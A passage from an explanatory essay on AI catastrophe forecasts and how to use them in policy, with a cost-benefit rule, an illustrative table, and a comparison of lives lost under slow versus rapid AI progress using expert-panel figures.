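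It would be better to ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe from any cause would be with rapid AI progress and with slow progress, because they wouldn't have to assign blame. The experts' median for rapid progress was 15 per cent by 2100, including 10 points attributed to AI. If other causes contributed the same 5 points with slow progress, the total would be 7 per cent, including 2 points attributed to AI. Rapid progress would then account for 8 of the 15 points, or 53 per cent. This is less than the two-thirds attributed to AI because slow AI progress also carries some risk. If rapid progress also helped to prevent pandemics, its contribution would be smaller still.

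Even the better question has a confounder. Rivalry between the United States and China could both speed up AI and make war more likely, so people who imagine rapid progress may also imagine a tenser world. Slowing AI would not necessarily end the rivalry. To predict the effect of a slowdown, forecasters have to estimate what would happen if only the pace of AI changed. Experiments can't test this, so each forecaster relies on their own idea of how the world works, and readers can't tell from the published number what that idea was.

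### When a precaution is worth its cost

A government can sometimes act without resolving any of this. A simple rule is that a precaution is worth taking if

(risk without it − risk with it) × loss avoided > cost

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the precaution's effect, not of AI's share of the blame. In the invented society, for example, repairing weak institutions cut the risk slightly more than removing the technology did, so a government should start with the repairs if they also cost less.

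The size of the risk still matters. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a collapse would cost $500 trillion and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size. The table shows whether the precaution would be worth $20 billion or $1 trillion.

| Risk of collapse | Reduction | Value of the reduction | At $20 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | $50 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
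| 1% | 0.1 points | $500 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 10% | 1 point | $5 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |

The expensive version is worth buying if the risk is 10 per cent, but not if it is 1 per cent. The cheap version is worth buying in both cases, because it is justified at any risk above 0.04 per cent. One sceptic in the 2023 project argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying is 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both are far too high. This argument holds for cheap precautions but not for very expensive ones.

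Slowing AI progress could also mean giving up benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel's median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. If that gap of about 1.1 million deaths a year lasted for 50 years, some 55 million more people would die under slow progress than under rapid progress.

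The same panel's median forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress. A catastrophe that just met the threshold would kill about 820 million people at today's population, so an 8-point difference in risk amounts to about 66 million expected deaths. On these figures, slowing AI would prevent slightly more deaths than it caused. But if the experts had overestimated the difference in risk by a factor of ten, slowing AI would prevent fewer than 7 million deaths and cause 55 million.

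This comparison is very rough. A catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, the gap in disease deaths might not last, and rapid progress could bring other benefits, such as longer lives in rich countries. The comparison also assumes that governments could slow AI down. Still, it explains why two people who both want to save as many lives as possible can disagree about whether to slow AI.

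### Sums made of guesses

Critics object that such calculations are meaningless because nobody knows the inputs. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that surveys asking for predictions hide the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. The wording of a question can also change the answers. In the tournament organisers' surveys of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples.

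The errors also multiply. Suppose the risk of collapse could be from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a precaution could remove from 1 to 30 per cent of that risk, and the loss could be from $50 trillion to $5,000 trillion. The precaution would then be worth between $500 million and $150 trillion, so someone who had already decided what to do could choose inputs to justify it. The problem gets worse if the loss includes all the generations who would never be born, because then even a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk seems to justify almost any expense.

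Grace replies that guessing is unavoidable, since "policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future". A government that refuses to estimate the risk and does nothing is acting as if the risk were too small to matter. Her argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting the numbers is a neutral choice, but it doesn't make them reliable. Grace herself advises treating them as rough estimates that need more thorough analysis.

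Running the calculation separately with each rival estimate is more useful than averaging them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this to assess whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh the danger of engineered diseases, using forecasts from both the tournament's experts and its superforecasters. For AI, the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12 per cent would make the invented precaution worth $60 billion, and the worried group's 20 per cent would make it worth $10 trillion. Both groups should accept it at any price below $60 billion, but between $60 billion and $10 trillion the decision depends on which group is right.

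Fixing old software flaws is probably on the cheap side of that line, and it would pay for itself partly by stopping ordinary criminals, as would much of the spending on resilience. A long worldwide halt to AI development is almost certainly on the expensive side. Anyone who proposes or rejects a halt is relying on a risk estimate that was still disputed after eight weeks of debate.
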